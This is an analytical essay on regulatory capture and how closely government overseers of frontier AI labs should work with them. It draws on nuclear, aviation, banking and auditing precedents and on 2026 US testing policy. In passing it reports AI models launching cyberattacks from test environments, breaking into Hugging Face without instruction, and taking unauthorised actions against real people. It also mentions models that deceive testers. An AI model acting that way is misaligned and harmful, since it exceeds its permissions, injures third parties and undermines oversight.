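Shared blame is a simpler problem. If an intelligence agency approves a lab's defences and a thief then gets through them, an honest report on the theft will embarrass both the agency and the lab. Leicht mentions that Anthropic's models have launched cyberattacks from the UK institute's testing environments. Any inquiry would have to examine the institute's precautions as well as the company's, so the institute would be a poor choice to lead it. But outsiders know about the attacks, so shared blame doesn't always keep a failure secret. A separate investigator would help. Leicht suggests one modelled on the US transport accident board, which can compel evidence but doesn't regulate, so it has no earlier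 approval of its own to defend.

### Relational distance in 96 agencies

Some of the broadest evidence on closeness comes from Peter Grabosky and John Braithwaite's 1986 comparison of 96 Australian agencies that regulated business. According to the summary in *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), agencies were more likely to cooperate with companies, and less likely to prosecute them, if they dealt with few companies, covered a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same companies, and recruited many inspectors from the industry.

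Grabosky and Braithwaite connected this with the sociologist Donald Black's idea of relational distance, or how socially far apart people are. According to Black, people use formal law more as that distance grows. For example, someone bothered by a noisy party is more likely to call the police instead of talking to the host if the host is a stranger.

A regulator of frontier labs would have most of these features even if nobody planned any integration. There are only a handful of labs, all in one industry, and the few people able to inspect them would have to visit the same labs repeatedly. Many of those people would come from the labs. A government that rejects close integration may therefore still end up with a regulator that is close to the labs. It could create some distance by giving the job to an agency that also regulates other industries, but the inspectors would know less about AI.

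Ayres and Braithwaite point out that the Australian findings fit two opposite explanations. The agencies may have been captured, or they and the companies may have learned through repeated dealings that they both did better by cooperating. The findings therefore don't show that cooperative agencies did a bad job. But the conditions that allow this kind of cooperation also allow capture and corruption, since an inspector who returns every month can slowly find out whether a manager is willing to pay a bribe. The usual precautions are to rotate inspectors, give them less discretion and have each agency cover several industries, but these all make useful cooperation harder too. In a lab, rotation would remove examiners at about the time they had learned to recognise unusual entries in the logs.

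The same research identified a group of agencies it called "benign big guns", which had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or stopping production on an oil rig, and almost never used them. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that a severe final penalty lets an agency be friendly most of the time, because companies know what will follow if friendliness fails. If so, a regulator could be both close and strong. But the data couldn't show whether these agencies achieved their aims, and an agency that never uses its powers looks the same from outside whether companies obey it or it has given up. Ayres and Braithwaite also warn that such an agency is vulnerable the first time it tries to use its greatest power and fails. The EU's AI Office, which can recall a model but has never done so, faces that risk.

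### A game between a regulator and a lab

Ayres and Braithwaite explain the overlap between cooperation and capture with a game adapted from John Scholz. In each round, a company either honours the purpose of the rules or evades them, and its regulator is either flexible or strict. A flexible regulator overlooks technical breaches as long as the company reduces the real danger, while a strict one insists on every detail. The table gives invented payoffs for a lab and its regulator, where the regulator's payoff represents public safety.

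| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Lab complies | Regulator 4, lab 4 | Regulator 5, lab 0 |
| Lab evades | Regulator 0, lab 5 | Regulator 3, lab 3 |

If the lab and the regulator meet only once, the lab does better by evading, whether the regulator is strict (3 instead of 0) or lenient (5 instead of 4). Likewise, the regulator does better by being strict, whether or not the lab evades. Both end up with 3, although both could have had 4 if the lab had complied and the regulator had been lenient.

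Repeated meetings can change this. Suppose the regulator plays "tit for tat", starting out flexible and then copying whatever the lab did in the previous round. If there is always an 80 percent chance of another round, the game lasts five rounds on average. A lab that always complies can then expect 5 × 4 = 20 points. A lab that always evades gets 5 points in the first round and 3 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + 4 × 3 = 17. If the chance of another round is only 40 percent, a lab can expect about 6.7 points from complying and 7 from evading, so it evades. Long relationships can therefore make labs behave better, provided that the regulator retaliates when they evade.

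Capture enters the game when the regulator starts to care about the lab's payoff. Ayres and Braithwaite represent this with a weight, α, which is 0 for an independent regulator and 1 for one that wants only what the company wants:

captured payoff = α × lab's payoff + (1 − α) × regulator's own payoff

A mildly captured regulator, with α = 0.3, gets 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 from being strict with a lab that complies. That is less than the 4 it gets from being flexible, so it no longer harasses well-behaved labs. It gets 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 0 = 1.5 from letting an evading lab off, which is less than the 3 it gets from being strict, so it still punishes evasion. Ayres and Braithwaite call capture efficient when a regulator's sympathy for the company moves both sides from mutual hostility to cooperation, which leaves both better off.

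But at α = 0.7, letting the lab off is worth 3.5, which is more than 3, so the regulator tolerates evasion. The lab then gets 5 points a round and the public gets nothing. With these payoffs, sympathy starts to help when α passes 0.2 and starts to do harm when it passes 0.6, so a regulator between those values is both reasonable and firm.

The lab has no reason to stop in that range, since it gains another point a round by pushing the regulator past 0.6. It will keep lobbying as long as the extra point is worth more than the lobbying costs. For some payoffs, there is no safe range. If the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 4, 3 and 0, leniency would begin at 0.2 and reasonableness only at 0.4, so any sympathy strong enough to make the regulator reasonable would already have made it lenient. Ayres and Braithwaite hope that training and professional pride can produce reasonableness without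 leniency, by making officials as ashamed of bullying an honest company as of letting off a dishonest one.

Their earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991), adds that many regulators probably aren't tempted to harass companies that comply. If so, sympathy for the lab brings little benefit in this game, and the danger of leniency remains. But the game assumes that the regulator can see whether the lab complied, which is the main thing closeness is supposed to make possible. A regulator that can't see this can't play tit for tat. It would do better by being strict whether or not the lab complies, and a lab that expects strictness either way has no reason to comply. The game therefore supports giving regulators access to the lab more clearly than it supports sympathy for the lab, though in practice regulators with access may become sympathetic.

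### Outside groups and the secrets that exclude them

Ayres and Braithwaite's own solution is to add a third party, which they call tripartism. A public-interest group, such as a trade union in workplace safety, would receive all the regulator's information, sit in on negotiations and have the same right as the regulator to take a company to court. If the regulator let off a lab that evaded the rules, the group could sue the lab itself.

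Capture is harder when independent groups can sue as well as the regulator. Suppose a lab must give up 0.4 points a round to win over any one body, and gains 1 point a round by switching from cooperation to evasion that goes unpunished. Capturing the regulator alone is then worthwhile. If two independent groups can also sue, the lab has to win over all three bodies, which takes 1.2 points, more than it gains. Groups can be bought or misled too, but members who know what is going on can replace their leaders or found a new group. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this to a market in which a company keeps its prices low for fear that a competitor will enter.

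There are two main doubts about tripartism. A 1993 critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, contends that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, so giving them more power is unlikely to serve the public. The other doubt is that campaigners may prefer a fight to a sensible agreement. Scholz found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective in US states where labour was more involved in it. But Scholz measured involvement by counting complaints, and workers may complain more because enforcement is bad. Ayres and Braithwaite think that groups become unreasonable mainly when regulators exclude them. A group that can't tell whether a company is complying is in the blind regulator's position, and always does better by demanding strictness.

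Secrecy is therefore probably the most serious part of the fusion critique as it applies to AI. A government can separate civil servants' duties and restrict their next jobs by law, but outside groups can't contest a decision they don't know about. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) points out that military AI is doubly secret, because companies keep the development of their models confidential and the armed forces classify how they use them. Journalists at The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

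Security clearances solve only part of this. A few cleared members of a group could examine the evidence, but they couldn't tell the other members what they had seen. The others then couldn't judge whether their representatives had done a good job or sold out, so the threat of replacement that keeps representatives honest would largely disappear. However, an agency could publish its decision to approve a model, the standard it applied and any objections, while keeping the technical details of an attack secret.

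### What the critics want instead

Critics of integration in AI agree on the danger but propose very different remedies. AI Now is concerned that the labs define what counts as safe. AI Now's Khlaaf and West begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and leave society to decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Labs promise instead that their models won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or saying exactly what would count.

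Khlaaf and West call the result "safety revisionism". In older engineering fields, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to help set a target, when a safety case should show that the system meets a target set by someone else. They also contrast general tests of AI models with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

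Contracts obtained by The Intercept supported AI Now's worry. According to an excerpt published by the AI Now Institute, the Pentagon engaged the labs for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which would include predicting the dangers of their own future products. Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessment. The Pentagon can reasonably answer that the labs know best what they are about to build, but this only justifies asking them for evidence, not letting them judge it.

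Khlaaf and West's 2025 paper is partly out of date, because it treated models' ability to cause harm on their own as speculative, and OpenAI's models have since broken into Hugging Face without being instructed to. Their central point still holds, because who decides the acceptable risk matters more when models are more dangerous. But labs set the thresholds largely because legislatures haven't, so closeness isn't the main cause of the problem they describe. A distant regulator without its own thresholds would also have to use the labs'. The paper is therefore a better argument for public standards than for keeping officials out of the labs.

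Leicht worries more that the state will take control and exclude everyone else than that it will be too lenient. Leicht predicts that each security scare will lead to a new restriction, which officials will later only partly lift. Once information is secret, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make decisions, and each decision gives them more knowledge that others lack. Leicht thinks this process can be made less harmful but not stopped, and proposes keeping civilian agencies involved, having Congress pass a law soon, and building up outside evaluators until they are better at testing models than the intelligence agencies. This is close to tripartism, except that the evaluators would mostly lack the right to sue. Their expertise also won't help them if officials refuse to share the models or the criteria.

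Thierer goes furthest and rejects government ownership, partial stakes and central control in any form. Thierer expects companies that depend on officials to compete for favours instead of customers, and the government to gain power over the information AI systems give the public. Thierer would rely on broad taxes or rules that apply to every industry. The Australian findings partly support this, since agencies that covered several industries were more willing to prosecute. But general rules don't give a regulator information about what happened inside a lab during testing, and Thierer's examples of economic regulation, such as airline fares, concern higher prices and less competition. Capture of a safety regulator may do a different kind of damage, which having no safety regulator would not prevent.

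All three accounts have to explain why the US government has repeatedly clashed with companies it works with, which it wouldn't have done if it had lost all adversarial distance from them. The German broadcaster DW reported in May 2026 that the Pentagon had signed agreements with seven technology companies to use their AI on classified networks, but had left out Anthropic over a dispute about safety restrictions on military use. Leicht adds that officials stopped Anthropic from widening access to Project Glasswing, told OpenAI to hold off releasing its 5.6 models, and imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5.

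These clashes refute the strongest form of Premise 3, in which cooperation leaves the state unable to act against a lab. They are weaker evidence that the state will act for safety. In the Pentagon dispute, the government wanted fewer restrictions than the lab did. Leicht attributes the controls on Fable 5 partly to the administration feeling left out by Anthropic. The delay to OpenAI's models is the best counterexample, because OpenAI was one of the Pentagon's seven suppliers. But delaying a public release does little harm to the Pentagon if the government can use the model in the meantime. The evidence of independence would be much better if officials stopped the government itself from using a model they considered unsafe.

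## What nuclear power, aviation, banking and auditing show

No government has worked closely with frontier labs long enough to show whether its officials can stay independent. But governments have kept inspectors inside nuclear plants and banks for decades, and they let aircraft makers check much of their own design work. Researchers have also measured what happens when auditors return to the same factory, or when the company they are checking pays them. These cases help distinguish things that arguments about integration often treat as the same, such as being physically near a company, taking its money and wanting it to succeed.

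### One agency with two jobs

Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and in 1954 told it both to encourage commercial nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History* describes how the AEC tried to protect the public without burdening the new industry so heavily that it couldn't grow. During the 1960s, more and more critics complained that the AEC's rules on radiation and reactor safety were too weak. The AEC also produced the country's nuclear weapons, so its interest in the technology went beyond electricity.

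In October 1974 President Ford signed a law that broke up the AEC. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, and a new research agency, which later became part of the Energy Department, took over development. Both the NRC and the Energy Department survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle 2025), the official history of the breakup.

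The split is good evidence that a dual mandate can make the public lose trust in a regulator, but concern about safety wasn't the only reason for it. The U.S. Senate committee that approved the bill also wanted to bring the government's scattered energy research together. One drawback was that the AEC's national laboratories and much of its technical staff went to the agency that promoted nuclear power. The accident at Three Mile Island happened only four years after the split. Separation removed a reason for the regulator to go easy on the industry, but didn't give it information about what was happening inside the plants.

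### Inspectors who live near the plant

Until the late 1970s, the NRC's inspectors travelled to plants from regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, and much of that reading records instead of watching people work, according to *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*, a 1983 report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. In 1978 the NRC began stationing "resident inspectors" at plants full time. It now has 119 of them at 57 locations.

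Resident inspectors watch daily work, follow up on equipment failures and check what the company tells them. The regional office sends specialists when they need them. The inspectors talk to a supervisor several times a week, and managers outside the plant oversee decisions about how serious a violation is and how to respond. An inspector who has become too friendly with the plant's staff can therefore fail to report a problem, but can't decide a penalty alone.

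Congress worried early on that constant contact would make resident inspectors less objective. The NRC limits how long they can stay at one plant. Its manual, *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, also calls for a manager to watch each inspector at work at least once a year and record the inspector's objectivity in an annual review. It requires each resident to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. The manual defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism toward the company.

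The limit on a resident inspector's stay at one plant has grown from three years to five in 1981, seven in 1998 and ten in 2025. The NRC justified the first extension partly by saying that objectivity had not been a problem. The later extensions had practical motives. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, expected a two-year suspension of the five-year rule to save $1.75 million. The NRC chose ten years because it was struggling to fill the posts (Safford's *Staff Requirements*, 2025).

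Longer stays do benefit safety. Residents told GAO they needed one to two years to get to know a plant, because designs and procedures differ. Under a three-year limit, an inspector would spend a third to two-thirds of the stay learning, compared with a tenth to a fifth under a ten-year limit. Some residents also said that isolated faults they had noticed early on came to form patterns, which led them to deeper problems. Visiting inspectors would probably have missed these.

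GAO doubted that the NRC needed to make rotation compulsory to keep resident inspectors independent. The NRC hadn't found objectivity to be a significant problem, and an inspector who compromised it by accepting free tickets from a utility employee worked from a regional office, not at a plant. Canada had kept two residents at each plant for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and its regulator knew of no case of lost objectivity. GAO preferred measures such as changing a resident's supervisor every three years. *Benchmarking*, the NRC's comparison with other US agencies, found none that worried about lost objectivity. Most of the Energy Department's site representatives stay at one facility for their whole careers.

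This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the agencies mostly relied on their own managers' impressions. The time limit may also have made little difference. In November 1997, residents had been at their current plant for an average of 1.4 years, and senior residents for 2.1. If they were typically halfway through their stays, a full stay lasted about three to four years, less than the five allowed. The clean record therefore comes mostly from fairly short stays and provides little evidence about what ten years at one plant would do.

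The NRC is keeping resident inspectors at nuclear plants but reducing some of its other checks. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* reports that plants will keep at least two residents, while teams from the regional offices should visit less often. A resident's judgement will then matter more, and fewer outsiders will be there to notice if it gets worse.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

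A new type of airliner can't carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that its design meets the safety rules. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives review and approve designs and test results on the FAA's behalf. They know the aircraft better than FAA officials do, but Boeing pays them, and their careers depend on managers who want the aircraft approved on time.

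The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

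The committee found several cases of Boeing's authorised representatives failing to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. Business Jet Traveler reports that one of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but didn't tell the FAA, and that Boeing didn't change the design enough in response. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to share this result, and the committee argued that one should.

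Delegation isn't always this dangerous. The FAA has used it in some form for decades, during which flying became much safer. Without it, officials might have examined fewer parts of each aircraft, and less expertly. It failed with the MAX because the people with the knowledge worked for Boeing, and the FAA's own staff knew too little to notice what Boeing's people had left out. The committee also concluded that Boeing had too much influence over the FAA's own decisions, so having officials decide every question might not have been enough.

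Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gives the FAA a say in who can act as a representative, and forbids managers to interfere with representatives' work for the agency. It also restricts the FAA from delegating the certification of critical new design features before its own staff have reviewed the assumptions behind them. But the representatives still work for Boeing, and an expert panel set up under the act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against them but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoffs.

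### Examiners inside the banks

US bank supervisors keep permanent teams of examiners at the largest banks. In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis.

Beim found that many people at the New York Fed thought its supervisors had shown "excessive deference" to banks and had therefore been less forceful in finding and following up problems. Examiners relied on good relationships with bankers for information and often believed a "non-confrontational style" would help (Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*). One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in". Senior officers asked Beim to remove this line, and he refused (PropertyCasualty360's *Inside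 the New York Fed*, 2014).

Beim's evidence is the best support among these cases for the claim that closeness itself does damage. The examiners had legal access to the banks' records, yet they still felt they needed the bankers' goodwill. But Beim collected opinions after a disaster and had no comparison group of examiners who worked elsewhere. He also blamed the New York Fed's own culture, which was too risk-averse to respond quickly. An examiner whose superiors dislike bold conclusions may go easy on a bank even without being close to its staff.

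### The same banks under two supervisors

A natural experiment in US banking comes closer to a controlled comparison. State and federal regulators take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a schedule fixed in advance. Researchers can therefore compare how both regulators treat the same bank, so neither will look stricter just because it examines worse banks.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used this schedule in *Inconsistent Regulators* to study banks with assets under $10 billion from 1996 to 2010. Examiners score a bank's overall condition from 1 (best) to 5. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported more bad loans when a federal examiner was in charge, which suggests they hid fewer of them. The federal examiners' strictness seems to have been warranted, because banks whose state regulators were more lenient were more likely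 to get into severe trouble later.

Both sets of examiners visited the banks, so nearness doesn't explain the difference. The 2012 version of the paper suggested that capture by the industry might explain part of it. In the 2013 version, Agarwal and colleagues attributed it to differences in the regulators' concern for the local economy and in their staff and funding. They found no support for the theory that state examiners were seeking jobs at the banks. A state official knows that a bank under pressure may stop lending to local businesses, and may be too lenient out of a sincere wish to help the state.

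The study leaves out the giant banks that Beim looked at, whose examiners may behave differently. But it suggests that changing supervisors between examinations is a safeguard, since a lenient supervisor can't protect a bank for long if a stricter one follows.

### What happened when supervisors moved away

Two studies found that banks behave worse when their supervisors are further away, which is the opposite of what we would expect if nearness mainly corrupted supervisors. One of them, *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021), used closures of field offices by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks and has more than 60 such offices. It compared banks whose local office had closed with similar banks in the same place at the same time. After a closure, the affected banks paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent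 more, all of which raised their risk of failure. Gopalan and colleagues think this happened partly because local supervisors gather information better.

*The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, by Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, also found that banks took more risk after closures. These banks had larger loan losses and failed more often during the financial crisis, in 2008 and 2009. The paper found that nearby supervisors made banks set money aside for bad loans sooner, restricted large payouts, and gave advice that improved returns for a given level of risk, so being close to a bank didn't only make supervisors stricter.

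These results count heavily against the idea that an overseer should simply keep its distance, but they have limits. A closure may also disrupt supervision by handing banks to examiners who don't know them, so some of the effect could come from lost experience rather than greater distance. The supervisors also worked from offices in the region rather than inside the banks. An examiner based nearby can learn a lot about a bank and still spend time with other examiners.

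### Who chooses the auditor, and who comes back

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

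Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many auditors reported readings just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

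This is the strongest evidence on how to keep an overseer honest, because Duflo and colleagues randomly chose which plants got the new system. But they changed several things at once, so their main comparison can't show whether assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally or repeating their measurements had the largest effect. Repeating the measurements was possible because chimney pollution is fairly easy to measure twice. The experiment also changed only the auditing. A regulator with the power to punish plants was already in place, and without it more honest reports might not have reduced pollution.

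*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Audit teams recorded fewer violations if a member had visited the supplier before, or if the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer. Teams with less experience, less training or only male members also recorded fewer violations.

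The auditors were not assigned at random, and the study counts recorded violations, not actual ones. A factory may have fewer violations on a return visit because it fixed the ones found last time. Still, the results fit with the NRC's practice of sending residents to other plants, since auditors got better with experience of many sites but seemed to become more lenient with experience of the same one. The results fit less well with the nuclear residents' claim that they found deeper problems after a year or two, probably because a factory audit is a short visit with a checklist, while a resident has to understand a complicated plant that differs from every other.

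### Which feature did the damage

The table gives a best guess at the cause in each case. The guesses about the AEC, the resident nuclear inspectors, the FAA and the New York Fed are based on history and testimony, and the others are based on measurement.

| Case | How near the overseer was | What probably did the damage | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC | Same agency as the promoter | Dual mandate | A separate regulator |
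| Nuclear residents | At the plant full time | None clearly shown | Decisions made off site, visits to other plants; effect unmeasured |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The company's own staff | Delegation, with no duty to disclose | Disclosure and protection from managers; partly effective |
| New York Fed | Teams inside the banks | Reliance on goodwill, timid superiors | None tested |
| State bank examiners | Same visits as federal examiners | Concern for the local economy, fewer resources | Turns with federal examiners |
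| Gujarat auditors | Visits to the plant | The plant chose and paid | Random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements |
| Factory auditors | Repeat visits | Familiarity, payment by the supplier | Experienced, well-trained teams |

Physical proximity is the main suspected cause of weak oversight only at the New York Fed and among the factory auditors, and the evidence in both cases has other explanations. In the two studies of closed bank offices, proximity helped. The damage is clearer where the overseer wanted the company to succeed, or where the company could choose who judged it. This evidence fits a fusion critique that blames shared interests much better than one that blames presence.

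Whether a company pays its inspector seems to matter mostly when the company can choose a different one. Fees from nuclear companies cover most of the NRC's budget, but those companies can't switch to another regulator, whereas the plants in Gujarat could hire a different auditor. There was a similar danger with Boeing's representatives, because Boeing controlled their pay and promotions.

These overseers failed mainly because they lacked information or the will to act, not because they lacked legal authority. The Atomic Energy Commission could refuse a licence, the Federal Aviation Administration could refuse to certify an aircraft, and the New York Fed's examiners could press a bank much harder than they did. The cases are therefore a poor guide to places like California, where the state has almost no power over frontier models.

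These cases also support only part of the precondition argument. Nuclear and bank supervision suggest that an overseer learns more about a complicated company by staying nearby for a long time. But an overseer can inspect a company closely and still keep a good deal of distance from it in everything else. The NRC gets its knowledge through a legal right to station inspectors at nuclear plants, and it doesn't promote nuclear power or own the plants.

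### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Most of these safeguards need many companies. The NRC can move resident inspectors among 57 locations, and Duflo and colleagues could draw on a pool of auditors for hundreds of plants. If there are five frontier labs and an examiner can spend three years at each, the examiner would work at all of them within 15 years, and every lab would know most of the examiners. Rotation would also send someone who knows one lab's secrets to work inside its closest competitor, which would give the labs a fair reason to object that a plant in Gujarat would not have.

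A lab changes much faster than a reactor. A resident inspector who spends two years learning a nuclear plant can use that knowledge for the rest of the stay, but a lab's training methods may have changed by the time an examiner understands them. This strengthens the case for a permanent presence, because occasional visitors would fall behind even sooner. But it also makes examiners more dependent on the lab's engineers to explain what is new, the kind of reliance on goodwill that Beim found at the banks.

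Experts are also scarcer in AI. The NRC has struggled for decades to fill its posts, even though many engineers understand reactors and utilities usually pay less than AI companies. In the year to autumn 1997, it lost 22 percent of its resident inspectors, including those who moved to other jobs at the agency. A lab could hire away a government's best examiners without meaning to influence anyone, and the remaining examiners would have less of the experience that made factory auditors better at finding violations.

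An AI overseer's performance is also harder to check. In Gujarat, an engineer could measure the same chimney again. Agarwal and colleagues could check whether banks that got lenient ratings later ran into trouble, because there were thousands of banks and some failed. There are too few labs for a study like that, so an examiner's leniency could go unnoticed for years.

The biggest difference between AI and these industries is that the government may want the product for itself. None of the quantitative studies covers such a case. State bank examiners were lenient because they worried about the local economy, but federal examiners, who had less reason to worry about it, could correct them. If a national government sees its labs as vital to its power, its officials have a similar reason to be lenient, and there is no higher level of government to correct them.

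The AEC is closer to this situation, and so is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small agency that came later and oversees safety at the US government's nuclear weapons sites. The board has two resident inspectors at each of five of those sites, according to the NRC's comparison. It shows that a government can put independent inspectors inside facilities it owns and badly wants to keep running. But the board can only make recommendations, which the energy secretary can reject.

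## The United States in 2026: testing led by security agencies

The nuclear weapons board can't enforce its advice, but Congress gave it a legal right to inspect. US officials who deal with frontier labs mostly have no such right. During 2026 they nevertheless obtained access to unreleased models, put the NSA in charge of deciding which models have dangerous hacking abilities, and formed an AI task force under the head of the intelligence services, all without a new statute. This fairly close integration depends on the labs' consent, so it is an early test of whether such ties make models safer and whether officials can still act against the labs.

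### CAISI's agreements with five labs

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. Its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and continue under updated memorandums, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI renegotiated its earlier deals to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

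The agreements give CAISI substantial access. By early May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Labs often provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, which help testers judge what someone who stole the weights could do with them. Testers learn little about this when a model refuses a request. CAISI can also test in classified environments and bring in specialists from other agencies. The EU's AI Office has far more legal power but didn't send its first formal requests for information until more than three months later.

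But the 40 evaluations did not necessarily make the models safer. NIST names no flaw that a lab fixed as a result, and it describes product improvements as voluntary, so a lab can ignore a finding and launch anyway. CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI, and it informs officials about international competition as well as risks. These roles give it some reason to want American models to look good, although this conflict of interest is much weaker than the AEC's was when it was building up the nuclear industry.

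CAISI's independence from the White House is also doubtful. Axios reports that Chris Fall became director after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the post within four days, but it gives no reason. Whatever the reason, a director who can lose the job that quickly will find it hard to publish a result the administration dislikes.

Testing models without their safeguards is also risky. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed that two models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safeguards. If something similar happened in a classified US test, the public might not find out.

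### The order that a phone call stopped

The White House invited AI executives to a ceremony on 21 May at which President Trump would sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Trump said he didn't want to do anything that might get in the way of the US lead over China.

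The law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that the draft was about as mild as a serious response to frontier AI could be, since labs would take part only if they wanted to. If even this was too much for the administration, they said, then voluntary cooperation was the most it would accept, not a starting point for something stronger. They also thought that the government had no reliable way of settling disagreements about AI and so would have to improvise in an emergency.

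Trump signed the order on 2 June, a week after their article appeared. The order's text was nearly identical to a leaked draft, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). It limits the government's early access to a model to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version. This change mattered most to Sacks, whom Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes as calling it a "game changer" because labs could now comply without delaying their releases.

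Within two weeks, the administration had gone well beyond voluntary cooperation and imposed a legally binding restriction on a model, which made the first complaint look wrong. The second complaint held up better, because the administration imposed the restriction through a private letter, outside the process that the order had just created.

### What Executive Order 14409 does

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, sets up a two-stage process. In the first stage, the security agencies create a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and choose a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models are above the threshold and therefore count as covered frontier models. The director has to consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, but they can't veto the decision.

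The second stage is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, not when the public does, so a lab that already planned to release to partners first may lose little time.

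Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order contains no penalty for a lab that does not take part. It also creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a lab that disputes a decision would need another legal ground.

Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, pointed out that only the second stage is voluntary. A lab can refuse to hand over its model, but it can't refuse the label or see the benchmark it is based on. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

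There are good reasons to give the NSA this job. It breaks into foreign networks, so its staff can probably tell an impressive demonstration from a real threat better than anyone at the Commerce Department. Keeping the benchmark secret also makes it harder for labs to train a model to fail it, and for attackers to learn which of the model's skills most worry the government.

However, the benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help make a biological weapon, or that regularly deceived its testers, would not become a covered frontier model for that reason. The timing is also a problem, because the NSA would normally first see a model shortly before its release, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them.

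The NSA also wants to use the models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean testing a model or using one, and Kosiba didn't say whether any developer had shared an unreleased system. Under a separate directive from June, the intelligence agencies must get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. So the officials who decide whether a model is dangerous work for an agency with orders to adopt it quickly.

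### Who checks the NSA?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside experts can catch its mistakes. If the threshold is too high, dangerous models will go unexamined, and if the test is badly designed, the NSA may not notice because it has only its own results to compare.

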